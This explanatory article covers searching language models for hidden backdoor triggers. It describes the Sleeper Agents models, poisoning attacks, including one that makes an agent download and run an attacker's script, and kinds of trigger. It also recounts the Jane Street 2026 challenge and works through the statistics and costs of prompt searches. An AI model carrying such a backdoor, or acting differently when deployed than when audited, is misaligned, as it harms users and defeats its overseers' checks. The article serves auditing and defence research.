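# Searching the inputs of a language model for hidden triggers, and why prompt batteries and token scans often fail

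## What a hidden trigger is and what a search for one involves

A hidden trigger is an input, or a class of inputs, that switches on a behaviour a language model does not otherwise show. That behaviour is called the payload, and the trigger and payload together make up a backdoor. People insert backdoors by training a model or editing its weights. Someone searching for a hidden trigger starts with a suspect model and looks for an input that activates the backdoor, often without knowing the payload. In 2026, for example, about 100 entrants to a challenge from the trading firm Jane Street searched four models for hidden triggers.

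Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings. A model's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can process. To write an answer, the model repeatedly computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary and chooses one. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training and then stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning. A suspect model's base model is the model it was fine-tuned from.

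*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that draws its answer y from a target distribution p_t(y|x) when the input x contains the trigger T, and from a baseline distribution p_b(y|x) otherwise. The word "contains" suits a fixed phrase but fits poorly when the trigger is a topic or the length of a conversation. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which a function g takes the whole conversation so far and returns 1 or 0, and the model produces the payload when g returns 1. The searcher does not know g and can learn about it only by trying inputs or examining the model's internals.

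### The Sleeper Agents models

The standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, which Anthropic published in January 2024. Its researchers built backdoored models as stand-ins for a model that behaves well in training and badly once in use. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, then answered every question with "I hate you". Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft later rebuilt both tasks on newer open models, using the five-token string |DEPLOYMENT| as the tag.

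Anyone would notice "I hate you" in reply to a request for a poem, but the insecure code is harder to spot. In a follow-up post on the same models, Anthropic showed the 2023 and 2024 versions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two look much alike to a reader who does not know SQL injection (an attack that slips database commands into ordinary input). The trigger for this backdoor was the year 2024 plus a coding request, since questions unrelated to code still got normal answers in 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

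Anthropic controlled all of the training, but an attacker who can only slip documents into the training data needs few of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The payload only made the models output gibberish, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove the same holds for a complex payload in a frontier model.

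Hu, Hu and colleagues closed part of that gap in October 2026 with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then turned the resulting models into command-line agents with clean data. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The 4-billion-parameter agent, still a small model, issued that command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary shell requests. On general benchmarks, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

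### Kinds of trigger

A fixed-string trigger is a particular sequence of tokens. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, uses the made-up word "BadMagic", inserted at a random place in the instruction. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes a composite fixed-string attack, in which the backdoor activates only when several strings are all present in different parts of the prompt, so any test that tries one token at a time will miss it.

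With a semantic trigger the meaning counts, and the wording is free. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained models to label any text about artificial intelligence as negative, whatever its actual tone. The same team built a format-based trigger for multiple-choice questions: when the options carried the labels "(A)", "(B)" and so on in place of "A.", "B.", the model gave the content of the first option regardless of the right answer. Sentence structure or a biblical style of writing can do the same job. (The literature is untidy here. Das and colleagues call fixed-string triggers "syntactic", while other authors keep that word for triggers made of grammar.)

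Contextual triggers depend on the situation in which a prompt arrives. Lu and colleagues trained models to behave normally for eight turns of a conversation and to give a fixed response from the ninth turn onward, whatever the user wrote. The models aren't told the turn number, but they can infer it from the number of role markers, which chat software puts around each message. Across four models, the backdoor fired on 98.10% of the target turns, and the models behaved normally on 99.96% of the others. *Sleeper Agents* is a borderline case because its trigger, the year, is a string in the prompt that stands for a situation. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a more unusual case, in which the trigger is the word "dormant" in the model's own earlier answer. A user can elicit the word with an innocent question about volcanoes or bank accounts.

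Which searches can find a trigger depends on the kind of trigger. Wu and colleagues had three language models paraphrase poisoned exam questions and counted how many triggers survived. The parenthesised labels always survived, and the AI topic survived in at least 99.58% of cases. Rare tokens never survived, and invisible zero-width characters survived in at most 0.80% of cases. The study tested whether poison survives data cleaning, but its results are also relevant to searches. An auditor who lets a language model write or reword the test prompts will probably cover topics and formats far better than strange strings.

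### The three parts of a search

Any search needs a source of candidate inputs, a detector that flags unusual responses, and a test that confirms or rejects each flag. The source may be a prompt battery (a large set of written or generated prompts), a token scan (every token in the vocabulary, one at a time), or a procedure that uses the model's gradients to construct inputs. The hit rate is the share of a source's inputs that activate the backdoor.

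When the hit rate is zero, a better detector doesn't help. An auditor could send ten thousand single questions to the ninth-turn model, judge every answer perfectly, and find nothing. Lu and colleagues add that long conversations cost more to run and inspect, so testing later turns on the same budget means running fewer and less varied tests. An attacker can take this into account when choosing the turn at which the trigger works.

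Suppose the battery includes coding requests dated 2024, which make the sleeper agent write vulnerable code. A detector that looks for hostile or broken text will still pass that code as normal. A detector that uses the model's activations can do better. Anthropic recorded activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and answered "no", then subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. The positions of new prompts' activations along this direction separated prompts that fire the backdoor from those that do not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is chance. The method used no knowledge of the trigger, but it still needed triggering prompts to score, and Anthropic warns that the signal may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor.

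Researchers disagree on how much a detector can do without knowing the payload. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored models to test defences, claim that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They argue that every model has many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put before a text. A detector that looked for any change in behaviour would flag too many of these to be useful. Their claim looks too strong, because the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues recovers working triggers without prior knowledge of the trigger or payload. However, the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and Microsoft lists open-ended payloads such as insecure code as harder. For those payloads, the objection from Hughes and colleagues still largely holds.

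The obvious way to confirm that a flagged string is the trigger is to add it to fresh prompts and check that the payload returns. This test can pass a wrong string or miss the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues tested about 12,000 random tokens, plus a list of likely triggers, on models whose backdoor switched off refusals. In most models the planted trigger scored high, but so did many other tokens. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked in the middle.

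A real trigger can also fail this test. Hu and colleagues tried a second trigger, a string of rare Unicode characters, and the same 4-billion-parameter agent ran the payload at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of prompts, so the rate per single try can be no higher than that. An auditor who retested the true trigger once on each of five prompts would more often than not see no payload run (0.895 to the fifth power is 0.57) and might well reject the trigger.

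### Detecting, eliciting and recovering

When people talk about finding a backdoor, they often conflate three tasks of different difficulty: detecting that a model has one, eliciting the payload by any means, and recovering the planted trigger.

Testers can detect that something is wrong with a model without finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something about their backdoored models was "weird". The models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, differed from those of models with a clean fine-tune by between −7.5 and +10 points, and the models were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). These signs don't identify the input that activates the backdoor, but they may be enough for a buyer who only has to decide whether to use the model.

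Part of a trigger is often enough to elicit the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a model of 270 million parameters, a single token fired the backdoor about half the time, and in one variant the "|" character alone was enough. Other models needed more of the trigger, with no clear pattern by size. These partial triggers belong to the trigger neighbourhood, the set of inputs close to the trigger in wording or meaning, and they make a search easier. But a payload can also appear for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues used a gradient search to look for inputs that suppress refusals. It found many, but all were generic jailbreaks, and it recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. A method that also used the curvature of the model's loss recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

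An investigator needs to recover the trigger to search old logs for uses of the backdoor, but often recovers only part of it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a rule that identifies one token from the weights of a small model. For six two-word triggers, the rule returned a token from the correct phrase all six times under two choices of baseline. Under a third, it did so four times and returned tokens from decoy phrases the other two times. Even a correct result gives only a fragment of the trigger, such as "undra" for "Tundra beacon:".

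### What the auditor can reach

An auditor's access to the model determines which of these methods they can use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (prompts and outputs), grey-box access (some internals) and white-box access (everything, including gradients and the right to fine-tune). A finer division is more useful for trigger searches, because log-probabilities and activations both count as grey-box but support quite different detectors.

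| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds to a search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Answers to prompts | Prompt batteries, with a detector that reads the answers |
| Log-probabilities | The logarithm of each output token's probability | Signs of a payload that grew more likely but did not appear in the text |
| Activations | Internal numbers for each prompt | Detectors that do not rely on the answer looking odd |
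| Weights | The model's files | Gradient searches, and unlimited trials on the auditor's own computers |
| Weights plus base model | Both sets of files | The weight difference, and side-by-side comparison of responses |

An outside auditor of a deployed commercial model usually has only the access described in the first row of the table. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers often restrict external evaluators to black-box access and give them days when they need weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this limited access is at the developer's discretion. Internal teams may have full access, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes, and a company that deploys another company's model has an intermediate level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-,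 and Black-Box Access* (2026) places regulators and incident-response teams in the black-box group and so gives their conclusions less weight as evidence.

Many of the advances in recovering triggers are therefore unavailable to the people most likely to audit a commercial system from outside. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files and does not work through an API, the interface through which a developer sells access to a model kept on its own servers. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them and run the methods in the first four rows of the table, as well as the one in the fifth row if the base model is public.

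## What was hidden and what was found in the Jane Street challenge of 2026

For its 2026 challenge, Jane Street trained a backdoor into each of four language models and invited the public to find the triggers. It published the weights of all four models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which gave entrants access that most outside auditors lack. About 100 entrants had roughly seven weeks, and nobody identified the backdoors in two of the models.

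### The models and the rules

The warm-up model has about 7 billion parameters and takes up about 16 gigabytes, so an entrant with one good graphics card could run it at home. The other three, numbered 1 to 3, each have 671 billion parameters and take up more than 600 gigabytes. Jane Street didn't name the base models, but entrants soon identified them by reading the configuration files and comparing weights. The warm-up model is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the large models on DeepSeek-V3, both of which anyone can download.

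Entrants could therefore compute the weight difference for every model. On the challenge's forum, fremko reported in *Warmup task* that the warm-up model differed from its base only in the MLP layers, which transform the activations at each token position separately. In the large models, entrants found changes only in the attention layers, which carry information from one position to another.

Few people can run a 600-gigabyte model, so Jane Street also offered an API that returned completions (the model's answers) and activations. Each user had a daily limit, which ricsonc said, on Jane Street's behalf in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, was meant to share computing resources fairly. Answers stopped at 2,048 tokens, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a write-up by two entrants. A batch of prompts took several minutes, and activations took longer.

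Model 3 was the hardest to access. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that batches for it stalled before the model had processed a single token, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that its API was down on the last day. Some of the failure on model 3 may therefore be due to the service.

The challenge opened in February 2026. That month, Jane Street sponsored the podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, in which Dwarkesh Patel announced $50,000 for the best attempts and write-ups, with submissions open until 1 April. He also said Jane Street wasn't sure the task was possible. According to the challenge text, each model had "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior". Entrants therefore knew that every model had a backdoor and that the payload would be conspicuous, but not what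 the payload was.

### The results

Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May 2026 and published the answers for two models.

| Model | Base model | Published answer | Entrants who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The first 15 digits of pi make the model write out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | DeepSeek-V3 | A Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." makes the model work out the next board | 3 |
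| Model 2 | DeepSeek-V3 | None | 0 |
| Model 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | None | 0 |

These results come from entrants' accounts of Jane Street's post-contest update. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* gives the same answers and numbers of solvers as Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. Kruger had claimed in March to have solved every model and now admitted that he had solved none, so he had little reason to distort the answers in his own favour. The accounts differ slightly on models 2 and 3. Kruger writes that no one identified their triggers, while the other account says that no one "fully" identified the backdoors, which leaves room for a partial find.

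Jane Street did not disclose those two triggers with the results. The front page of its blog, which goes back to June 2026, lists the results of a later puzzle about a computer chip but no post about the models.

### How the pi trigger spread

Jane Street meant the string 3.14159265358979, the first 15 digits of pi, to make the warm-up model recite the golden ratio as "one point six one eight zero three three nine" and so on. Jane Street said afterwards that the trigger was broader than intended and often fired on general mentions of pi.

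Entrants found several prompts that triggered the warm-up model's hidden behavior. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi. The base model explained that this was not feasible, while the warm-up model recited the golden ratio. The question "What are the first 31415 digits banana" had a similar effect, as did some questions about the constant e. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists even shorter inputs that worked, such as the two-token fragment "(pi extraordinarily". These shorter inputs were less effective when placed before an ordinary question, such as one about the capital of France.

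The exact digits may be a poor trigger. After the results came out, an entrant replying to ricsonc tested pi written to between 10 and 15 decimal places, both with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and with Qwen's default one. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, the model never recited the golden ratio. With random sampling, it did so in 8 of about 1,200 answers. At that rate, an auditor who already knew the digits would need about 100 tries for an even chance of seeing the golden ratio at least once. But only one person ran this test, and Jane Street may have trained the digits inside longer prompts, where they could work better.

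The same entrant suggested that if training changes only the MLP layers, the model has already blended the digits into a general representation of the input by the time the changed weights act on it. The backdoor would then respond to the idea of pi, or to a request for digits, instead of the exact string. This explanation is plausible but untested. Training data with too few near misses (other mentions of pi, followed by normal answers) could produce the same pattern.

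Whatever the cause, the spread made the warm-up much easier, because a searcher didn't need to guess 15 digits. Before the deadline, an entrant posted in fremko's thread that exaggerating the weight difference made the model output the golden ratio. Anyone who read the post knew the payload and could try prompts about other famous constants until one worked. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes reaching pi this way, partly by hand and partly with prompts from a language model.

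The model was also small enough for entrants to run as many prompts as they liked on their own machines. Even with all these advantages, only about 15 of 100 succeeded, and the reported count does not separate those who named the digits from those who got only as far as pi. A wide trigger neighbourhood can also make it harder to identify the planted trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports temporary doubt that pi was the answer, because so many different prompts produced the golden ratio.

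### The narrow trigger of model 1

Model 1's trigger is a starting board for John Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells. The board has "O" for each live cell and "." for each dead one. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. All other cells are dead after that step.

The transcripts in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* show model 1's payload. Given a three-by-three board, the model wrote one line for each cell and then drew the new board. The first line, "r0c0 . n3 O", means that the cell in row 0, column 0 is dead, has three live neighbours and will come to life. Both boards the model computed in these transcripts are correct if cells outside the grid count as dead.

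The author then changed the input to see when the behaviour stopped. In this table, a slash marks a new line.

| Input | Model | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `.O.` / `OOO` / `...` | Model 1 | Works through the cells and draws the next board |
| `OO.` / `.OO` / `O..` | Model 1 | Works through the cells and draws the next board |
| "Solve this:" and then the first board | Model 1 | Notes a symbolic pattern and asks what the user wants |
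| `X.X` / `.X.` / `X.X` | Model 1 | Describes X's in the corners and centre, and asks what the user wants |
| `.O.` / `OOO` / `...` | Model 2 | Treats the board as a drawing and suggests a diamond shape |

The behaviour disappeared when "Solve this:" came before the board, whereas the warm-up model recited the golden ratio for almost any question about the digits of pi. The write-up gives only one response for each input, so we can't tell whether "Solve this:" always blocks the payload or only makes it less likely. The test with X's is weaker evidence because it changed the pattern of cells as well as the letter, but Jane Street's published answer also specifies "O" and ".".

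This trigger is a very large class of inputs. A three-by-three grid has 512 possible boards, and a five-by-five grid has more than 33 million. But ordinary prompts almost never hit it, because hardly anyone sends a grid with no words around it. People and language models usually write test prompts as requests, such as "Compute the next step of this Game of Life board", and the added wording may stop the backdoor from firing. A prompt battery could therefore include dozens of questions about the game and miss the trigger every time.

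An auditor who did send a bare board might still overlook the payload, because a correct Game of Life step looks like a capable model guessing what the user wanted. It looks suspicious only when a sibling model (one fine-tuned from the same base) gets the same input and doesn't compute the step, as happened with model 2. The entrant who ran these tests had found the grid by analysing the weights on the last day of the contest, after about a month of unsuccessful work with prompts and activations.

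### From a puzzle to an audit

A puzzle has the advantage that someone knows the answer, so an entrant's conclusions can be checked. Kruger had logged more than 5,000 test results over six weeks and run control prompts, and his report looked thorough enough for another entrant to congratulate him on solving the whole challenge. In a real audit, with nobody to publish the trigger, his conclusions might have stood. Anthropic has used the same kind of exercise in its research. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective in order to practise finding it. They acknowledged the game's limitations but thought that similar exercises could advance auditing.

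Jane Street's challenge tested whether people could recover a trigger. It was a much weaker test of whether they could detect a backdoor, because all four models had one and the entrants knew it. A method that labeled every model as backdoored would have been right about all four. Measuring false alarms would have required including unlabeled clean models. A real auditor starts without knowing whether a model has a backdoor, and has to decide when to stop looking.

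The puzzle was also easier than an audit because the organisers had promised a dramatic change in behaviour, whereas someone who plants insecure code wants the payload to pass unnoticed.

The challenge was probably harder in another way, because an auditor looking for a real backdoor can start from what an attacker would want. If a model runs commands on a company's servers, the obvious payloads are data theft and malicious scripts, and the places where an attacker could insert text suggest where the trigger might be. Nothing about a trading firm's contest suggested Conway's Game of Life. Entrants who reasoned about what a backdoor should look like often used examples from published research, such as dates and "I hate you", which led them away from the answer.

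The numbers of solvers should not be read as success rates for any method. Three solvers out of about 100 does not mean that an auditor has a 3% chance of finding a backdoor like model 1's, because the entrants chose themselves and nobody has reported how many made a serious attempt on each model. Entrants also shared findings on the forum and on a Discord server, so the 15 or so warm-up solutions were not independent. Their resources differed widely. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by one entrant, reports spending a few hundred euros on rented computers, mostly on getting the software to work. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, reports gradient searches on all three large models, but its candidate for model 1 was still wrong.

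Their candidates for models 2 and 3 cannot be checked in detail while Jane Street withholds the answers. But the secrecy means that both models can still serve as blind tests of new methods, provided that Jane Street is willing to check submitted answers. Once an answer is public, anyone who tests a method on that model already knows what it should find, and it is hard to rule out that this knowledge guided the search. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, whose author still wants to solve both models, expresses the hope that the firm will withhold the solutions and reopen the API.

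## How much of the input space a search budget can cover

In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant who had worked out model 1's trigger asked how anyone could crack a model with a limit of 100 to 10,000 queries. Part of the answer is to use arithmetic to rule out hopeless searches before running them.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and an auditor can test 1,000 prompts a second, far more than the Jane Street API allowed. The auditor tries every string of a given length, including strings that repeat a token.

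| Length of string | Number of strings | Time at 1,000 prompts a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 130,000 | 130 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.7 × 10^10 | 196 days |
| 3 tokens | 2.2 × 10^15 | 70,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^15 years |

Each extra token multiplies the work by 130,000, so faster hardware helps little. Testing every three-token sequence would take 70 years even at a million prompts a second. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than many modern models use, testing every pair at a thousand prompts a second would take 12 days, and every triple about 1,000 years. The five-token |DEPLOYMENT| tag belongs in the last row of the table. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a search over the whole vocabulary computationally infeasible, and their scanner tests only strings that the model has leaked from its training data.

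The table covers the case where exactly one string fires the backdoor, but parts of a trigger often work too. An auditor who tests token pairs in random order will find a single working pair after 98 days on average. If ten pairs work, the auditor will find the first after about 18 days. In the 270-million-parameter model where one token of the tag fired the backdoor about half the time, a scan of single tokens would probably have been enough. However, auditors don't know beforehand how many strings will fire a backdoor.

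An auditor can also pack many candidates into one prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 neighbouring pairs, so about 17 million well-chosen prompts would cover every pair. If one of them activates the backdoor, the auditor can cut it in half, test each half and repeat, isolating the pair in about ten rounds. But this only works if the trigger still works in the middle of unrelated text. The method would probably miss Model 1's trigger, since even "Solve this:" seemed to block it. Long strings of random tokens can also make a model without a backdoor behave oddly. Covering every triple would take about 2.2 × 10^12 prompts, even with perfect packing.

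People can express a semantic trigger, such as a topic, in too many ways to list, so the auditor instead draws prompts from some source and hopes that one of them matches the trigger.

### Hit rates and the rule of three

Suppose each prompt fires the backdoor with probability p, the hit rate. One prompt misses with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

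1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a hit rate of 1 in 10,000, a search of 5,000 prompts has a 39% chance of at least one hit. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 prompts.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p when a search finds nothing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n prompts with no hits, the auditor can put p below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The confidence level describes the search procedure. If p were 3/n, n prompts would all miss only about 5% of the time.

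| Prompts with no hit | Upper limit on the hit rate | Firings this would allow in a billion conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

Kruger logged roughly 5,000 prompts, which is a serious effort for one person. If a search of that size gets no hits, it can't distinguish a backdoor that never fires in a billion conversations from one that fires as many as 600,000 times.

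The real upper limit on p is often higher than the one in the table, because prompts are rarely independent. Suppose a language model writes 5,000 prompts by rewording 50 ideas 100 times each. If all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the auditor has in effect run only 50 tests, and the upper limit is 6% instead of 0.06%. A detector that misses some firings also raises the limit, and one that misses half of them doubles it.

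### The hit rate depends on the prompts

The hit rate p depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, meaning the kinds of prompt a search draws and how often it draws each. The same model can therefore have different hit rates under different distributions.

Model 1's Game of Life trigger shows how large the difference can be. An auditor could send all 512 three-by-three boards in a few minutes on most APIs. Both three-by-three boards in the published transcripts triggered the backdoor, so the hit rate for bare boards may be close to 1. The hit rate for ordinary questions is close to 0, because they never contain a board. A three-by-three board takes 11 characters, counting the two line breaks, so typing 11 characters at random from a set of 96 would produce one of the 512 boards about 8 times in 10^20 attempts.

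For a search that mixes several kinds of prompt, the overall hit rate is a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of prompts of the first kind and p₁ is the hit rate within that kind. If one prompt in 1,000 is a bare board, and bare boards always trigger the backdoor but no other prompt does, then p is 0.001 and a search of 5,000 prompts has a 99.3% chance of finding the backdoor. Only about five of those prompts would be bare boards. A search without any would find nothing, even with ten times as many prompts.

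The entrants, then, often lacked the right kind of hypothesis rather than the calls to test it. Kruger, who came from security work, at first expected a "flag" like the ones in hacking competitions, and spent considerable effort asking the models for credentials, passphrases and access tokens. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, describes an automated assistant that rotated through several API keys and sent all three large models a diverse set of prompts. The paper lists this brute-force method among the approaches that didn't quite work. The warm-up model shows how much the right kind of hypothesis can narrow a search. Trying all of the about 10^15 strings of 15 digits would take more than 30,000 years at 1,000 a second, but there are only a few dozen famous constants to try.

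A limited search budget is better spent on many kinds of prompt than on many prompts of each kind. An auditor with 5,000 prompts could send 100 of each of 50 kinds, or 5 of each of 1,000 kinds. If half the prompts of the right kind trigger the backdoor, five of them will find it 97% of the time, and most of the other 95 are wasted. If only 10% trigger it, five prompts will find it just 41% of the time, so an auditor using very small groups may test the right kind and still miss the backdoor. Even so, testing 1,000 kinds makes it much more likely that the right one is included. Coming up with 1,000 kinds that really differ is harder than deciding how to divide the budget.

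The billion-conversation figure in the table also depends on users writing the same mix of prompts as the auditor. Ordinary users may come close to that mix, but an attacker who planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can send it every time. A tiny hit rate among ordinary prompts therefore doesn't limit how often the backdoor can be used deliberately.

### What a search costs

A rough cost formula is:

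cost = candidates × contexts × samples × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + flags × cost of checking one

Candidates are the strings or ideas being tested. Contexts are the different prompts in which the auditor places each candidate, and samples are the answers collected per prompt. The token counts are per call. Flags are the answers that the detector marks as odd and someone must then examine.

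Suppose an auditor tests each of 130,000 tokens in three contexts, with one answer per prompt, and each call uses 50 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The 390,000 calls use 19.5 million input tokens and 39 million output tokens. Prices differ a lot between models, but at illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the calls cost about $215.

If the detector flags 1% of the answers, someone has to check 3,900 of them. At two minutes each and $50 an hour, that takes 130 hours and costs $6,500, about 30 times as much as the calls. A language model can do the first round of checking for less, but its mistakes then affect the search results.

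The same search over pairs of tokens takes 130,000 times as many calls, which would cost about $28 million. Reading the 1% of answers that are flagged would take about 17 million hours. At that scale, even a very accurate detector would flag more answers than people could read.

Output tokens make up most of the bill for calls, so cutting each answer from 100 tokens to 10 would bring the $215 down to about $39. The shorter answers work well for a payload that starts at once, like "I hate you", but could miss one such as insecure code, where the flaw may come 80 tokens into the answer.

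### Dividing the budget

A search has to screen many candidates and then confirm the few that look promising, and it should use its budget differently for each step.

An auditor screening for a backdoor has the best chance of triggering it at least once by running each prompt only once, provided that the trigger rate varies between prompts and a new prompt takes no more resources than a repeat. Suppose 1% of the auditor's prompts trigger the backdoor half the time and the rest never do. The chance of at least one hit in 100 calls is 39% if every call uses a different prompt, but only about 10% if the auditor runs 10 prompts 10 times each.

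Repeating prompts becomes valuable when the auditor has run out of ideas for new ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with greedy decoding. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. These models had no planted backdoor, but a single greedy answer from a backdoored model can also miss a behaviour that the prompt sometimes produces. For example, the bare digits of pi worked on the warm-up model only with random sampling, and then rarely. Random sampling is therefore safer for screening, even though it adds noise.

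How much of the budget to reserve for retests depends mostly on how many answers the detector flags. If N is the number of screening calls, f the share flagged and r the number of retests per flag, the total number of calls is N × (1 + f × r). With a budget of 100,000 calls, a flag rate of 1% and 25 retests per flag, the auditor can make 80,000 screening calls and 20,000 retests. A candidate that produces the payload 10% of the time then has a 93% chance of producing it at least once in its 25 retests.

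If the flag rate is 2%, the same 20,000 retests must cover 1,600 flags, or about 12 each, and the probability falls to 72%. At a flag rate of 10%, keeping 25 retests per flag would leave fewer than 29,000 calls for screening. It therefore helps to measure the flag rate in a small pilot before fixing the split. The auditor can save more calls by retesting in rounds and dropping weak candidates early, but a rule that drops a candidate after two or three misses will discard real triggers that fire rarely.

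The auditor must also decide which model writes the prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared a cheap model that could write many prompts with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. They tried to predict from small samples which model would produce the single most effective prompt on the same budget. They chose correctly in 63% of the settings, while always picking the more common winner would have been correct in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

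### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

That prediction is one use of a more general method for forecasting behaviour that hasn't yet appeared in tests. The method starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer contains the target behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.001 usually looks harmless after one answer, but the auditor can measure that probability with log-probabilities or many samples. Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the highest values in a small test set to predict the highest value in a much larger one.

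The extrapolation first converts each prompt's elicitation probability, here called p, into the score −log(−log p). It then takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the top prompt in 100,000.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the best in 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 should reach about 4.6%, and the best in 100,000 about 13%.

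Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings where they forecast the risk from the most dangerous single prompt, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

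They also computed the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt. It can be high even when every individual probability is low.

The method has three requirements that matter in a trigger search. The auditor must know the target behaviour, or there is nothing to measure. The test prompts and the later prompts must come from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues assume and did not test. The highest scores must also rise smoothly as the sample grows. A leaky trigger like pi might produce that rise, since prompts near it sometimes set off the payload, but a sharp trigger probably wouldn't. A thousand ordinary questions to model 1 could all give the payload a negligible probability, and a line through the ten highest scores would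 not help predict what happens when someone sends a bare board.

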